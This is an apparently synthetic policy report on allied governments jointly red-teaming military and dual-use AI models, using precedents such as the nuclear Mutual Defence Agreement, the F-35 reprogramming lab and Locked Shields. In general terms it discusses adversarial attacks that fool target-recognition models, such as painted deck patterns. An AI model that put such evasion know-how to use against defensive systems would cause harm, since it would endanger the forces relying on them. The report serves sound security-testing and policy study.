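# Joint red-teaming of AI models in defence and dual-use infrastructure among allied states

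## What joint red-teaming is and why allies consider it

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, within agreed limits. Computer-security teams have done it for decades, with one group playing the intruder and reporting how far it got. In joint red-teaming, two or more governments share the attack work, the findings or both. Allied states have reason to consider it for the AI systems that serve their armed forces and for dual-use systems, which have both civil and military uses. It is awkward to carry out because its purpose is to learn how an ally's system fails.

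The ship-recognition case is an invented example. A contractor in state A builds a model that identifies types of ship in drone camera images, such as frigates, tankers, ferries and fishing boats. States A, B and C all fly drones that carry it. A is the owner state, the state that built the model under test or has legal power over the company that did. B and C are partner states, allies that take part in the test but do not own the model. B can test the model on a wooden boat that its fishermen use but that is rare off A's coast, and C can draw on its navy's file on how a likely opponent disguises its supply ships.

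### How it differs from other tests

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper led from Carnegie Mellon University, calls the imitation of an adversary the defining feature of red-teaming. Other tests do not imitate an adversary. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or images with known answers, and it produces an average score. For the invented ship model, it might be ten thousand stored photographs. A buyer would learn from the score how often the model is right on similar photographs, but not whether a captain could fool it by painting his deck. In acceptance testing, the buyer checks that the delivered system does what the contract requires under conditions the contract names, but an opponent can choose different conditions.

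A wargame also has an opponent, but it tests a plan or a commander's judgement by having people make decisions against other people in an imagined conflict. The UK Ministry of Defence treats wargaming and red-teaming as related, and issued its *Wargaming Handbook* as a sister publication to its red-teaming guide. None of these tests replaces the others. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) places AI red-teaming within the wider work of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and warns that it is not a complete solution.

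Officers, civil servants and engineers from allied states could agree to "red-team" a model together but expect different work, because the term has several meanings. British defence often uses it for work unrelated to attacking software. The UK Resilience Academy's page on the *Red Teaming Handbook*, a Ministry of Defence guide, describes teams that challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, notes that among AI developers, red-teaming a general-purpose model often means discovering what it can do, whereas a computer-security team would look for a way in.

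### Attackers, defenders and the control team

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names the teams in an exercise by colour. In its *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry, the red team mounts mock attacks and the blue team defends, typically over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions, while a neutral group referees. According to the *white team* entry, this group helps to set the rules of engagement and the measures of success, enforces the rules, watches the exercise, keeps it from harming real operations, and normally draws the lessons afterwards. The white team, more plainly called the "control team", can also stop the test.

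In the invented ship-recognition case, the red team would try to make the model mislabel ships. The defenders would be the drone operators who see its labels and the contractor's engineers who maintain it. The control team would decide, among other things, whether the attackers may interfere with a drone in flight or only feed images to a copy of the model on the ground. It would also answer to three governments, which makes a joint exercise harder than an ordinary one.

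How much of a system a red team should be allowed to attack is disputed. Sinha and colleagues want one team to test both the model and the conventional software around it, because an intruder will attack the weakest part, which on a drone could be the radio or the update server. They also report an opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from conventional software, and that computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For military systems, Sinha and colleagues' position seems stronger because the model is deployed as part of a larger system.

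### Which systems are in scope

Five sorts of system come up, and they need rather different attacks:

- Target recognition. The ship model is an invented instance. A real one is the software with which drones and ground vehicles tracked military targets in a 2023 trial under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, described in Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023).
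- Autonomous vehicles, such as the uncrewed underwater vessels of the three AUKUS navies.
- Language models that support decisions, for instance by summarising surveillance reports for a commander. Shoker and colleagues warn that such a summary can introduce errors that then affect a military response.
- Frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, that armed forces buy. OpenAI has brought ChatGPT to a US military platform which, by the count in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, has 3 million users.
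- AI in power, telecoms or ports. A program that schedules cranes at a harbour where both container ships and naval transports load would qualify.

### Four degrees of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on such tests without putting their attackers in one room. The right-hand column of the table uses the invented ship-recognition case.

| Degree | What passes between governments | Invented ship-recognition case |
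|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Test procedures, tools, evaluation datasets | B sends A its procedure for testing disguised ships; each state tests alone and keeps its results |
| Sharing findings | Results, in more or less detail | A warns B and C that certain deck patterns defeat the model, perhaps without handing over the patterns |
| Testing in parallel | Access to the same model, then results | B and C each attack their own copy and compare notes with A |
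| Testing as one team | People, tools and live access | Attackers from all three states work together under one control team |

Sharing methods is the least demanding form of cooperation. Shoker and colleagues note that states can share how they test without revealing information about their models, and that some experts imagine even adversaries doing so. Sharing methods alone does not meet the definition of joint red-teaming above, because the states share neither attacks nor findings.

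The middle two degrees, sharing findings and parallel testing, have civilian examples. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to improve their exchange of information on AI security, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This agreement shares findings, or at least sets up the means to share them. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes something close to parallel testing, in which Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give models before release to both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies.

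The degrees of joint red-teaming do not rank simply by how much trust they involve. An owner state that gives a partner a copy of its model to test has given away a great deal, but gains nothing if the partner does not share its findings.

### The case for testing jointly

Allies increasingly run the same models, so a flaw in one model can affect several forces. In the clearest public case, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models, and it already had partnerships with national cybersecurity agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Allies also plan to share defence hardware. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* describes sensors and weapons that are to fit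 the uncrewed underwater vessels of all three fleets, with the first in service by 2027. Some suppliers also sell to governments across the Atlantic. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) counts six contracts between the top five American defence start-ups and European governments, and eight between the top five European ones and the US government. Those counts are small, and a firm may sell each customer a different version, so they are better evidence of shared suppliers than of shared flaws.

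Testing skill is also scarce, and a partner state may have better red-teamers for a given job even if it has less money than the owner state. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said NATO and Five Eyes partners cannot match American scale. But Britain, which has no major AI developer of its own, has drawn interest for its testing. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work in this area.

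Allies also hope that separate teams will find different flaws. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers mentioned an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but they left out the scanning and vulnerability analysis that cyber teams routinely do. Kennedy and colleagues record the complaint that a developer's in-house testers know too much about the product, favour the developer's own list of harms, and are too similar to one another.

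How much a second or third team adds depends on how independent the teams are. If each of *n* teams independently has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 40%, three teams reach about 78%. If all three use the same tools and had the same teachers, the figure could stay close to 40%. Sharing methods, the mildest form of cooperation, therefore reduces the benefit of the closer forms. The evidence above compares different professions, and outsiders with insiders. It is less clear that teams from different nations differ as much. The closest test that Kennedy and colleagues describe, a Singaporean exercise across nine countries and languages, looked for cultural bias in language models. For the invented ship model, national teams would probably differ in their knowledge of local boats and local enemies.

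The last argument, and perhaps the best of the four, is about trust in combined operations. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* observes that differences in procedure, systems and standards already slow coalitions down. Acting on a label from state A's model requires an officer from state B to take one more thing on faith. A could send B a written account of the model's limits, but Shoker and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to verify such documents, and they recommend collaborative red-teaming to support them. Joint red-teaming would let B's officers see the model fail and learn roughly when it does, so they could discount its labels accordingly. They might well trust the model less as a result, which would also be useful.

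### The case against

A leak does more lasting damage here than in ordinary computer security, where engineers can often fix a flaw with a small change to the code. Many AI flaws have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying doctored images that fool image classifiers but have made little progress on defences, according to Sinha and colleagues. A leaked list of the deck patterns that fool the invented ship model could stay useful to an enemy for as long as the drones fly. The risk of a leak also grows with each state that holds the list, by the same formula as the chance of finding a flaw. If each of three states had an invented 5% chance of leaking the list, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%.

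Governments also fear giving away an advantage. Shoker and colleagues say that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require too much transparency about their capabilities. They had both rivals and allies in mind, so the reluctance ought to be weaker among allies, though allies also compete for arms sales and keep secrets from one another. They suggest that because safety research is separate from performance research, states can cooperate on the first and withhold the second. This works tolerably for a language model, because states can discuss how it refuses requests for bomb designs without explaining how they developed its capabilities. It works badly for a model that recognises ships, because showing where the model fails also reveals what it can detect.

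Fear of embarrassment is the objection to joint testing that officials are least likely to put in writing. A joint test lets customers see a product fail. A contractor in state A with export orders from B and C therefore has strong reason to want flaws found at home first, as does A's defence ministry, which approved the model. They are likely to delay the test or narrow it so much that it cannot reveal anything damaging.

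Partner states also worry about depending on the owner state, which decides whether there is a model to test at all. In 2026 the United States reportedly asked its developers to withhold new models from AISI before release, then reversed itself (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A partner that lets its own testers go because the joint programme covers the work would be badly placed if access stopped.

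### What the public record shows

Joint work on civilian frontier models exists but is more limited than the announcements suggest. The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models* reported that the two countries agreed in April 2024 to carry out at least one joint safety test. In October 2026 Narayan said that AISI was assessing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government and developers. Britain and Canada have made less progress. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to regular exchanges on evaluation methods, but they are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

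Allied armed forces also test AI together in the field. AUKUS held trials between 2023 and October 2026, and American and allied operators tested AI support for battle-management decisions in Las Vegas, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*. At NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants built and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, Yeni Şafak reports. But testing whether equipment works together is different from red-teaming, which is an organised attempt to break it. Whether the equipment works together is also still an open question. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, credits the partnership's technology arm with important mechanisms for experimentation but says it will ultimately be judged by whether it delivers.

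There is no known public record of a standing allied programme for red-teaming classified military AI. The closest thing is a research effort by American, British and Canadian defence agencies. ITPro's *UK, US, and Canadian defense agencies team up to drive cybersecurity research* describes its work on AI that defends networks on its own, simulated networks for testing that AI, and what makes an AI system trustworthy. A programme in which allies attacked one another's fielded models would probably be secret, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that none exists.

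## What allies have tested together before

Allied states have tested weapons and military software together for more than sixty years, and some of the rules they developed could apply to testing AI. Leaving aside civilian precedents such as attack tests on banks, the four most relevant come from defence. They range from an exchange of nuclear weapon designs between two states to an exercise in which 41 states defend simulated power grids against hackers. In each case the partners had to decide what to share and who would control the test site.

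### The 1958 agreement on nuclear weapons

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that cooperation. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* recounts that the two allies then ran separate programmes and that Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. In October 1957 President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2024). The US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement followed in 1958. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes it as the most comprehensive agreement of its type that the United States has with any country. Congress had to change the law before the two countries' scientists could exchange nuclear information again, and allies who want to test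 secret AI systems together may also need to change their laws.

Under the agreement, the two governments decide together what information they need to share about defence plans, training, the study of enemy weapons, delivery systems and military reactors. For the design of the weapons themselves, the state that holds the information consults the other and then decides alone whether the other needs it. These terms appear in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024). A similar split might suit the invented ship-recognition case. States A and B could decide together what B's drone crews need to know about the model, while A alone decided whether to reveal how the contractor trained it. But B's red team would probably learn most from the training details, which A could refuse to share.

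The agreement sets firm limits even between these two states. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* notes that it does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. Neither state may pass what it receives to a third state unless the supplier agrees or has already given that state the same thing. This is a form of originator control, the rule that a recipient of secret information may not pass it on without the consent of the state that produced it. In the invented case, if B used A's secret information to help find a flaw, it could not warn C until A consented.

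Much of the exchange happens in joint working groups of scientists. *Joint Working Groups*, in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, lists sixteen of them in 2002, on subjects that include warhead physics, manufacturing practices, accident response and code development. The groups held 61 meetings in Britain and 120 in the United States during 2001, nearly one a month for each group. The warhead physicists' meeting in Britain in October 2000 included people from all three American weapons laboratories. This routine contact probably did as much as the treaty text to make the exchange work.

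Joe Pitt-Rashid, a British defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee in October 2024 that few people are qualified to work on nuclear weapons, so it helps to have separate scientific communities who can look afresh at each other's problems (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). His evidence supports the hope that national teams will find different flaws, but he was there to defend the treaty and offered no measurement of the benefit. The two communities also differ because each has designed its own warheads. Even now, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency describes the latest American warhead project as "separate but parallel" to the British one, Los Alamos reports. This difference may not carry over to AI, where a partner state that has never built a large model might have less to add.

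A partner that can test AI only on the owner state's premises could lose its chance to test if the owner stops testing, as happened to Britain at the Nevada Test Site. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory at Columbia University counts 24 British nuclear tests there between March 1962 and November 1991. In Hansard (1990), a defence minister said that all the British tests there had been joint activities with the United States. In Hansard (1992), another minister said that US legislation provided for three more between July 1993 and September 1996. Britain never carried them out, because the United States had stopped testing altogether. It helps if a partner can offer something in return, as Britain did in 1962 when it let the United States use its Christmas Island site in the Pacific.

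In 2024 the two governments made the whole agreement permanent. Until then, the part covering transfers of nuclear material and equipment had an end date. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) identifies the removal of that date as the key change. Removing it also ended Parliament's regular occasion to examine the agreement. Pitt-Rashid at first described many of the changes as housekeeping, then withdrew the word under questioning. He also accepted that Britain gains more from the agreement than the United States does.

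Even with the pact made permanent, either state can end information sharing at certain times if it gives a year's notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. If the two disagree about what the text means, they can only consult each other. A year's notice would still help AI testers. AISI had no comparable protection in the 2026 dispute over its access to American models.

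Another clause covers inventions. If British scientists invent something with the help of American information, the British government must assign its rights in the United States to the US government, but it keeps a free licence for its own purposes and for mutual defence. The same applies in reverse. Joint red-teamers would soon face a similar question of ownership. Suppose B's team, while attacking the hypothetical ship-recognition model, writes a program that generates deceptive deck patterns. B would want to try the program on other models, but A would want to restrict access to it. The two states would find it much easier to agree on who owns attack tools before anyone had written one.

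### Mission data for the F-35

Several allies fly the F-35, an American fighter jet, without holding its source code, but they can write their own mission data. This data lets the aircraft and its crew sense, identify, locate and counter threats, as King explains in *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*. A mission data file describes the operating environment and what the pilot may meet there. Ground crew load it from a portable hard drive before the flight, according to The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US* (2020).

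Partner nations had to bargain for their own laboratories for this work. *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* reports that in October 2014 the head of the F-35 programme announced a compromise that would relieve the busy American laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and let partners set up theirs. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom planned one together. After its 2015 election, Canada decided to reconsider its fighter purchase, which left Australia and the United Kingdom to fund the laboratory in equal shares. According to AIN's *UK/Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020), the laboratory produced files in temporary rooms at Eglin from June 2018 and opened its own building in February 2020. It kept Canada in its name, and the first two Canadian officers arrived in 2024.

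The laboratory is on an American base, next door to its American counterpart (AviationPros, *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB*, 2020). Its staff answer to their own air forces. In April 2024 the British and the Australians revived a former unit, No. 80 Squadron, to run it (King, *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission*, 2024). Janes, the defence publisher, describes two separate but linked squadrons, which develop, verify and validate the files so that each country can quickly carry out its own missions. Presumably the separation lets each air force keep some data to itself while sharing machines and expertise.

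This is probably the most useful precedent for a classified military model, because it shows that allies can adapt a system and check the result without seeing how all of it works. In the invented case, A could give B and C a locked laboratory on its own territory. B would add pictures of its wooden fishing boats, C would add its file on disguised supply ships, and both would watch how the model's labels changed. A would not have to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

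But a mission data team only needs the aircraft to respond correctly to the file it has written, whereas a red team testing another state's software may need to examine parts that the state has closed. If A's source code had a flaw, B's laboratory might see its effects but could not trace the cause. The schedule is also discouraging, because more than five years passed between the compromise and the opening of the building, and a developer would have replaced an AI model several times in that period.

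### Hypersonic flight tests under AUKUS

Hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, are expensive to test because each flight needs a long empty range, extensive tracking equipment and a vehicle that is usually lost. In November 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia agreed to test them jointly through the Hypersonic Flight Test and Experimentation (HyFliTE) project, part of the technology arm of AUKUS. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon announces hypersonic testing pact with UK, Australia* that the three countries planned up to six flight-test campaigns by 2028, funded from a $252 million pool.

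These figures are plans from the day of the announcement and do not show how many flights have succeeded since. The announcement promised better facilities, more frequent tests and a freer flow of information, but it gave no details of the campaigns, including which ranges the partners would use or which results each would keep. A state hosting a campaign on its own range would normally control access and safety there, whoever paid for the missile.

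Before the project began, the United States and Australia had worked on hypersonic flight together for more than 15 years, Albon writes, including a secretive programme of about a decade that ended in 2017. In 2020 they began another programme, this one to develop a missile for fighter aircraft, and the US Air Force used its results in a weapons programme. Britain therefore joined two partners who already knew each other's methods. Three states that began joint red-teaming without such a history should expect to go more slowly, and they should decide early whether one of them may use findings that all three paid for to build its own product.

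Allies can also share test facilities without funding them jointly. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, describes test and evaluation agreements that let the United States and an ally use each other's facilities and pay for each use. When she wrote, the United States had such agreements with eleven states, including Australia and Sweden. The agreements also let the United States post staff to a partner's facility for a joint project. She suggests that allies could buy and sell AI testing this way, since plans for jointly funded test centres often run into problems with budgets and political coordination.

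Her proposal looks practical, but it would solve only part of the problem. Hypersonic testing is hard to do alone because ranges and flights are expensive. For a language model, skilled attackers, secure computers and permission to use the model are scarce, and permission can't be rented like time on a range. The case for shared ranges is stronger for the invented ship-recognition model. To find out whether a painted deck fools it in rain or low sun, someone has to fly a drone over a real ship, and B's coast may have weather that A's does not. Stanley-Lockman also argues that an ally has better reason to trust a system that behaves predictably in the ally's test environment, which is unfamiliar to the system.

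### Two broader programmes

Most allies will never have an arrangement like the nuclear one, but they do have programmes that admit more states by requiring each to reveal less.

The Technical Cooperation Program brings together defence scientists from the Five Eyes countries. It grew out of the same October 1957 declaration that led to the nuclear agreement. Its members share research and run trials on ideas that have not yet become particular weapons, normally at the host state's facilities, but they withhold the designs of the systems they later build. That would suit work on how to attack image-recognition models in general, but would be less suitable for attacks on a model that A's drones already carry. The same five states also have a joint test and evaluation agreement, which Stanley-Lockman lists alongside the bilateral ones. It might take over when an idea becomes equipment.

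Locked Shields is a yearly cyber-defence exercise that the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) has organised since 2010. Teams from the participating states defend a simulated country's networks against real-time attacks. Four nations took part in the first edition. The April 2026 edition had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, puts the number of participants at nearly 4,000. The number of nations has not grown since 2025. The participants formed 16 multinational teams, according to *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website.

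The organisers of Locked Shields invent its power grids, air defences and voting networks, so no state has to expose a real system. They added the election system in 2026 (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). The states share their time, people and some of their methods. CCDCOE controls the networks from its main site in Tallinn, and teams can connect remotely, as the Norwegians, the Icelanders and a NATO team did from Lillehammer. Because the exercise involves little secrecy, it can admit states outside the alliance. Ukraine defended in a joint team with Romania and Moldova, and participants usually come from private companies, armed forces and governments (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026).

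The exercise is organised around defence, so most participants practise defending systems, whereas a red team attacks them. An AI version could have most participants attack instead. In the invented case, A could train a stand-in model on public photographs of ships and invite forty states to fool it. They would learn to work together, and might discover a type of attack that nobody in A had considered. Only the stand-in would be red-teamed jointly. A would then have to check privately whether each attack also worked on the real model, and it might not tell the others what it found.

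Teams in a competitive exercise such as Locked Shields have reason to keep effective techniques to themselves. In 2025 the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). Organisers of a joint red-team exercise could similarly award points for an attack only after another state's team has repeated it.

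### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A missile's design may stay the same for years, so a test result remains useful, but a developer may change an AI model every month. Stanley-Lockman warns that testers can validate such systems only for the setting where they test them, and that existing certificates may not cover behaviour a system picks up later. Allied arrangements move far more slowly. Six hypersonic campaigns in four years would be one every eight months, and the two governments have amended the nuclear agreement ten times in 66 years. If A's contractor updated the invented ship-recognition model monthly, a joint team on the hypersonic timetable would test one version in eight.

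How serious this is depends on the system. Armed forces can freeze a model for a year or longer if they prefer known faults to unknown ones, and A might well do so with its drones. Companies that sell general-purpose models have less reason to delay updates. The F-35 laboratory suggests a partial remedy in either case. Its permanent staff can rework a file when the threat changes, whereas a flight-test campaign has to assemble people and equipment each time. Joint red-teaming of a model that changes often would also need a standing team.

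Copying is a bigger difficulty. The nuclear agreement covers material that the recipient has mixed with its own and can no longer tell apart. The recipient may transfer some of the mixture to another state if it keeps as much as the supplier sent. This rule is sensible for uranium but would be useless for a model, because the recipient could keep the original, give another state a perfect copy and still comply fully.

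Model weights need more protection than the rules on who may see documents, under which the two governments have exchanged secret weapon designs for decades. Both weights and designs are easy to copy, but stolen weights are easier to use. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs nuclear material, factories and specialists, whereas an enemy could run a stolen copy of the ship-recognition model on an ordinary computer and try deck patterns against it until one worked. A frontier model needs more powerful machines, but a thief could rent those. The owner state therefore has good reason to prefer the locked laboratory to sending out copies.

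The last difference is ownership. Shoker and colleagues note that most developers of large general-purpose models are not governments, so companies would have to take part in many cooperative measures. Private ownership is not an obstacle in itself, since allied customers for the F-35 have their laboratory even though a private company, Lockheed Martin, builds the aircraft. But Lockheed Martin builds it for governments, and the US government decides what foreign customers may have, whereas a frontier developer sells mainly to the public and chooses its own release dates. The invention clause in the nuclear agreement obliges a government to hand over rights only to the extent that the government or a body it controls owns them. An AI treaty modelled on that clause would not cover a company's model unless the owner state also passed a law or the company signed a contract.

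The hypothetical ship-recognition model therefore fits the older pattern fairly well, because a government ordered it and can control who receives it. None of the precedents fits a commercial frontier model nearly as well. The table lists the two programmes in the fourth precedent separately because they differ in membership and legal basis.

| Precedent | Depth of exchange | Membership | Legal basis |
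|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 | Very deep: weapon-design information, nuclear materials and, until 1991, joint explosive tests | United States, United Kingdom | Dedicated treaty, which required a change in US law |
| F-35 reprogramming laboratory | Moderate: partners write and check mission data but do not hold the source code | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom, on a US base | Arrangements within the F-35 programme |
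| HyFliTE hypersonic tests | Moderate: flight tests, facilities and pooled money | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Agreement under the technology arm of AUKUS |
| Technical Cooperation Program | Limited: research and early trials | The five Five Eyes states | Memorandum between defence ministries, not a treaty |
| Locked Shields | Shallow: practice on simulated systems | 41 nations in 2026 | No treaty of its own; a NATO-affiliated centre organises it |

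## Choosing which states take part

An owner state that wants help testing a secret model will probably start with allies it already works with. Five existing groups could supply partners: Britain and the United States as a pair, AUKUS, Five Eyes, NATO, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links civilian testing bodies. They differ in what their members have agreed to do together, how safely they can exchange secrets and how well they can test AI. They range in size from two members to 32, and each extra state may find flaws that the others missed but could also leak the list of flaws.

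### What each extra state adds

This example again uses an invented 40% chance that each team independently finds a given flaw, and adds an invented 2% chance per year that each state leaks the findings. The table also shows a less hopeful case in which, for half of the flaws, the teams think so alike that either all of them find the flaw or none does.

| States | Flaws found if teams are independent | Flaws found if teams think alike about half of them | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
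|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 4% |
| 3 | 78% | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 10% |
| 32 | Nearly 100% | 70% | 48% |

If the teams are independent, a second team adds 24 percentage points to the share of flaws found, a third adds 14 and a fifth adds only 5. Each additional state also raises the risk of a leak by nearly 2 points. The best group size depends on how bad a point of leak risk is compared with a point of undiscovered flaws. If they are equally bad, the group should grow to seven states. If leak risk is five times as bad, the group should stop at three, and if it is ten times as bad, at two. When the teams think alike about half of the flaws, these limits fall to five, two and one, where one means that the owner state should test alone.

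A leak could plausibly be ten times as bad, since it would expose the whole list at once. The risk also grows the longer the flaws remain. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak reaches 26% with three states and 96% with 32.

Partners are rarely equal, and special knowledge is a better reason to invite a state than general skill. In the invented ship-recognition case, suppose that A's team finds 50% of the flaws, B's 40% and C's 10%. A and B together find 70%, and adding C raises this to only 73%. If C also guards secrets badly and has a 10% yearly chance of a leak, the risk for the three states is about 14% instead of 6%. On those numbers A should leave C out, but they don't account for the file that C's navy holds on disguised supply ships, which would reveal flaws that A and B might never find.

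### Britain and the United States

The United States and Britain have the clearest mandate to test AI models jointly, though it covers civilian models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum under which the two countries' testing institutes would share information, exchange staff and work together on safety evaluations. AISI also lists shared access to models among the memorandum's terms. Some of this work began fairly quickly. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, report that by December 2024 the institutes had begun to evaluate frontier models from three leading companies before release. They thought Britain might be ahead in learning how to do the most sensitive security tests.

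Britain also spends more on its institute. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent at $10 million. The comparison overstates Britain's lead, because American testing does not all happen in one agency. Zelikow and colleagues mention plans for secure computing at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories, which have their own budgets.

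Military cooperation between Britain and the United States is at an earlier stage. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced on 22 September that work was starting on an AI and autonomy partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The two bodies are to speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities", which would presumably require testing, but the announcement does not mention joint red-teaming. It also reports that a British-built underwater drone called Excalibur had fired a heavyweight torpedo, developed by the United States and Australia, in British waters the week before. This was the first time either Britain or the United States had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The firing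 was a demonstration and provides little evidence of how the drone's software would cope with an enemy trying to deceive it.

A two-state arrangement ends if either state withdraws. Britain has reason to worry about this after the 2026 dispute over access to American models. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes anxiety in Westminster about an American "kill switch", and concern among some policymakers that Britain is becoming more dependent on an ally it cannot trust. Adding a third state would not solve this if the United States still owned every model under test, but if one state withdrew, the other two could still test other models together.

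### AUKUS and Five Eyes

AUKUS adds Australia and a record of joint military equipment trials, including trials of the uncrewed systems on which a model like the invented one would run. It has difficulty turning those trials into equipment. Writing for ASPI in December 2026, Bryce Barros warned that the partnership's technology arm risks "generating activity without consistently delivering operational capability". A successful experiment equips a crew only if someone uses the result to decide what to develop, buy and field. Barros wants the partners to begin with a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or a change of tactics would solve it, and experiment only on what remains.

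Barros would judge AUKUS not just by the number of demonstrations, but by how well equipment performs against agreed requirements and how long it takes to reach its first users. His criticism also applies to joint red-teaming. Three governments could hold an exercise, record forty flaws in a model and fix none of them. A better measure than the number of flaws found would be how many serious ones the governments fixed and how many months that took.

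Security clearances are another obstacle. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, recommends a more transparent and efficient system for the AUKUS states to vet people for each other's clearances. If they still lack such a system, a joint team could wait a long time for permission to work together. A state choosing partners should ask how many of each partner's skilled testers hold clearances it will accept, which may be far fewer than the partner employs.

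Five Eyes has the best channels for sharing secrets. Stanley-Lockman suggests that its intelligence-sharing agreements make it easier for defence scientists to exchange sensitive data, and notes that the five states had shared data for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone imagery with AI. Their scientists have also built and tried software together. At an exercise in Australia in November 2018 involving 450 people from the five countries, engineers tested a system intended to let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles. Stanley-Lockman lists components from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, but none from New Zealand, so even in this close group the partners contributed unequally.

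Five Eyes has no public mandate to red-team AI models. Its cyber security agencies came closest to the subject on 22 June 2026, in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which six agency leaders signed, two of them American. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence in computer networks, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The remedies they urged on company boards were familiar ones:

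- disconnect systems that do not need to be online;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old software that nobody supports;
- limit who can reach critical systems;
- rehearse for a breach.

None of this commits the agencies to test a model together, and the June statement, which calls on companies to act, is weak evidence that the agencies plan to attack models themselves. They do call their partnership "deep and transparent" and stress how much they depend on sharing threat information. A flaw in an ally's AI system is arguably a threat of the same kind, so the agencies could probably report one through existing channels.

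Britain and Canada went further on 13 October 2026, when they renewed their May 2024 AI security partnership. The table sorts the terms that the Cabinet Office published according to how firmly they are worded.

| Status | What the two governments announced |
|---|---|
| Promised | Regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods; better information-sharing, with "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports; work on compatible security standards |
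| Under consideration | Staff exchanges; coordinated evaluations |
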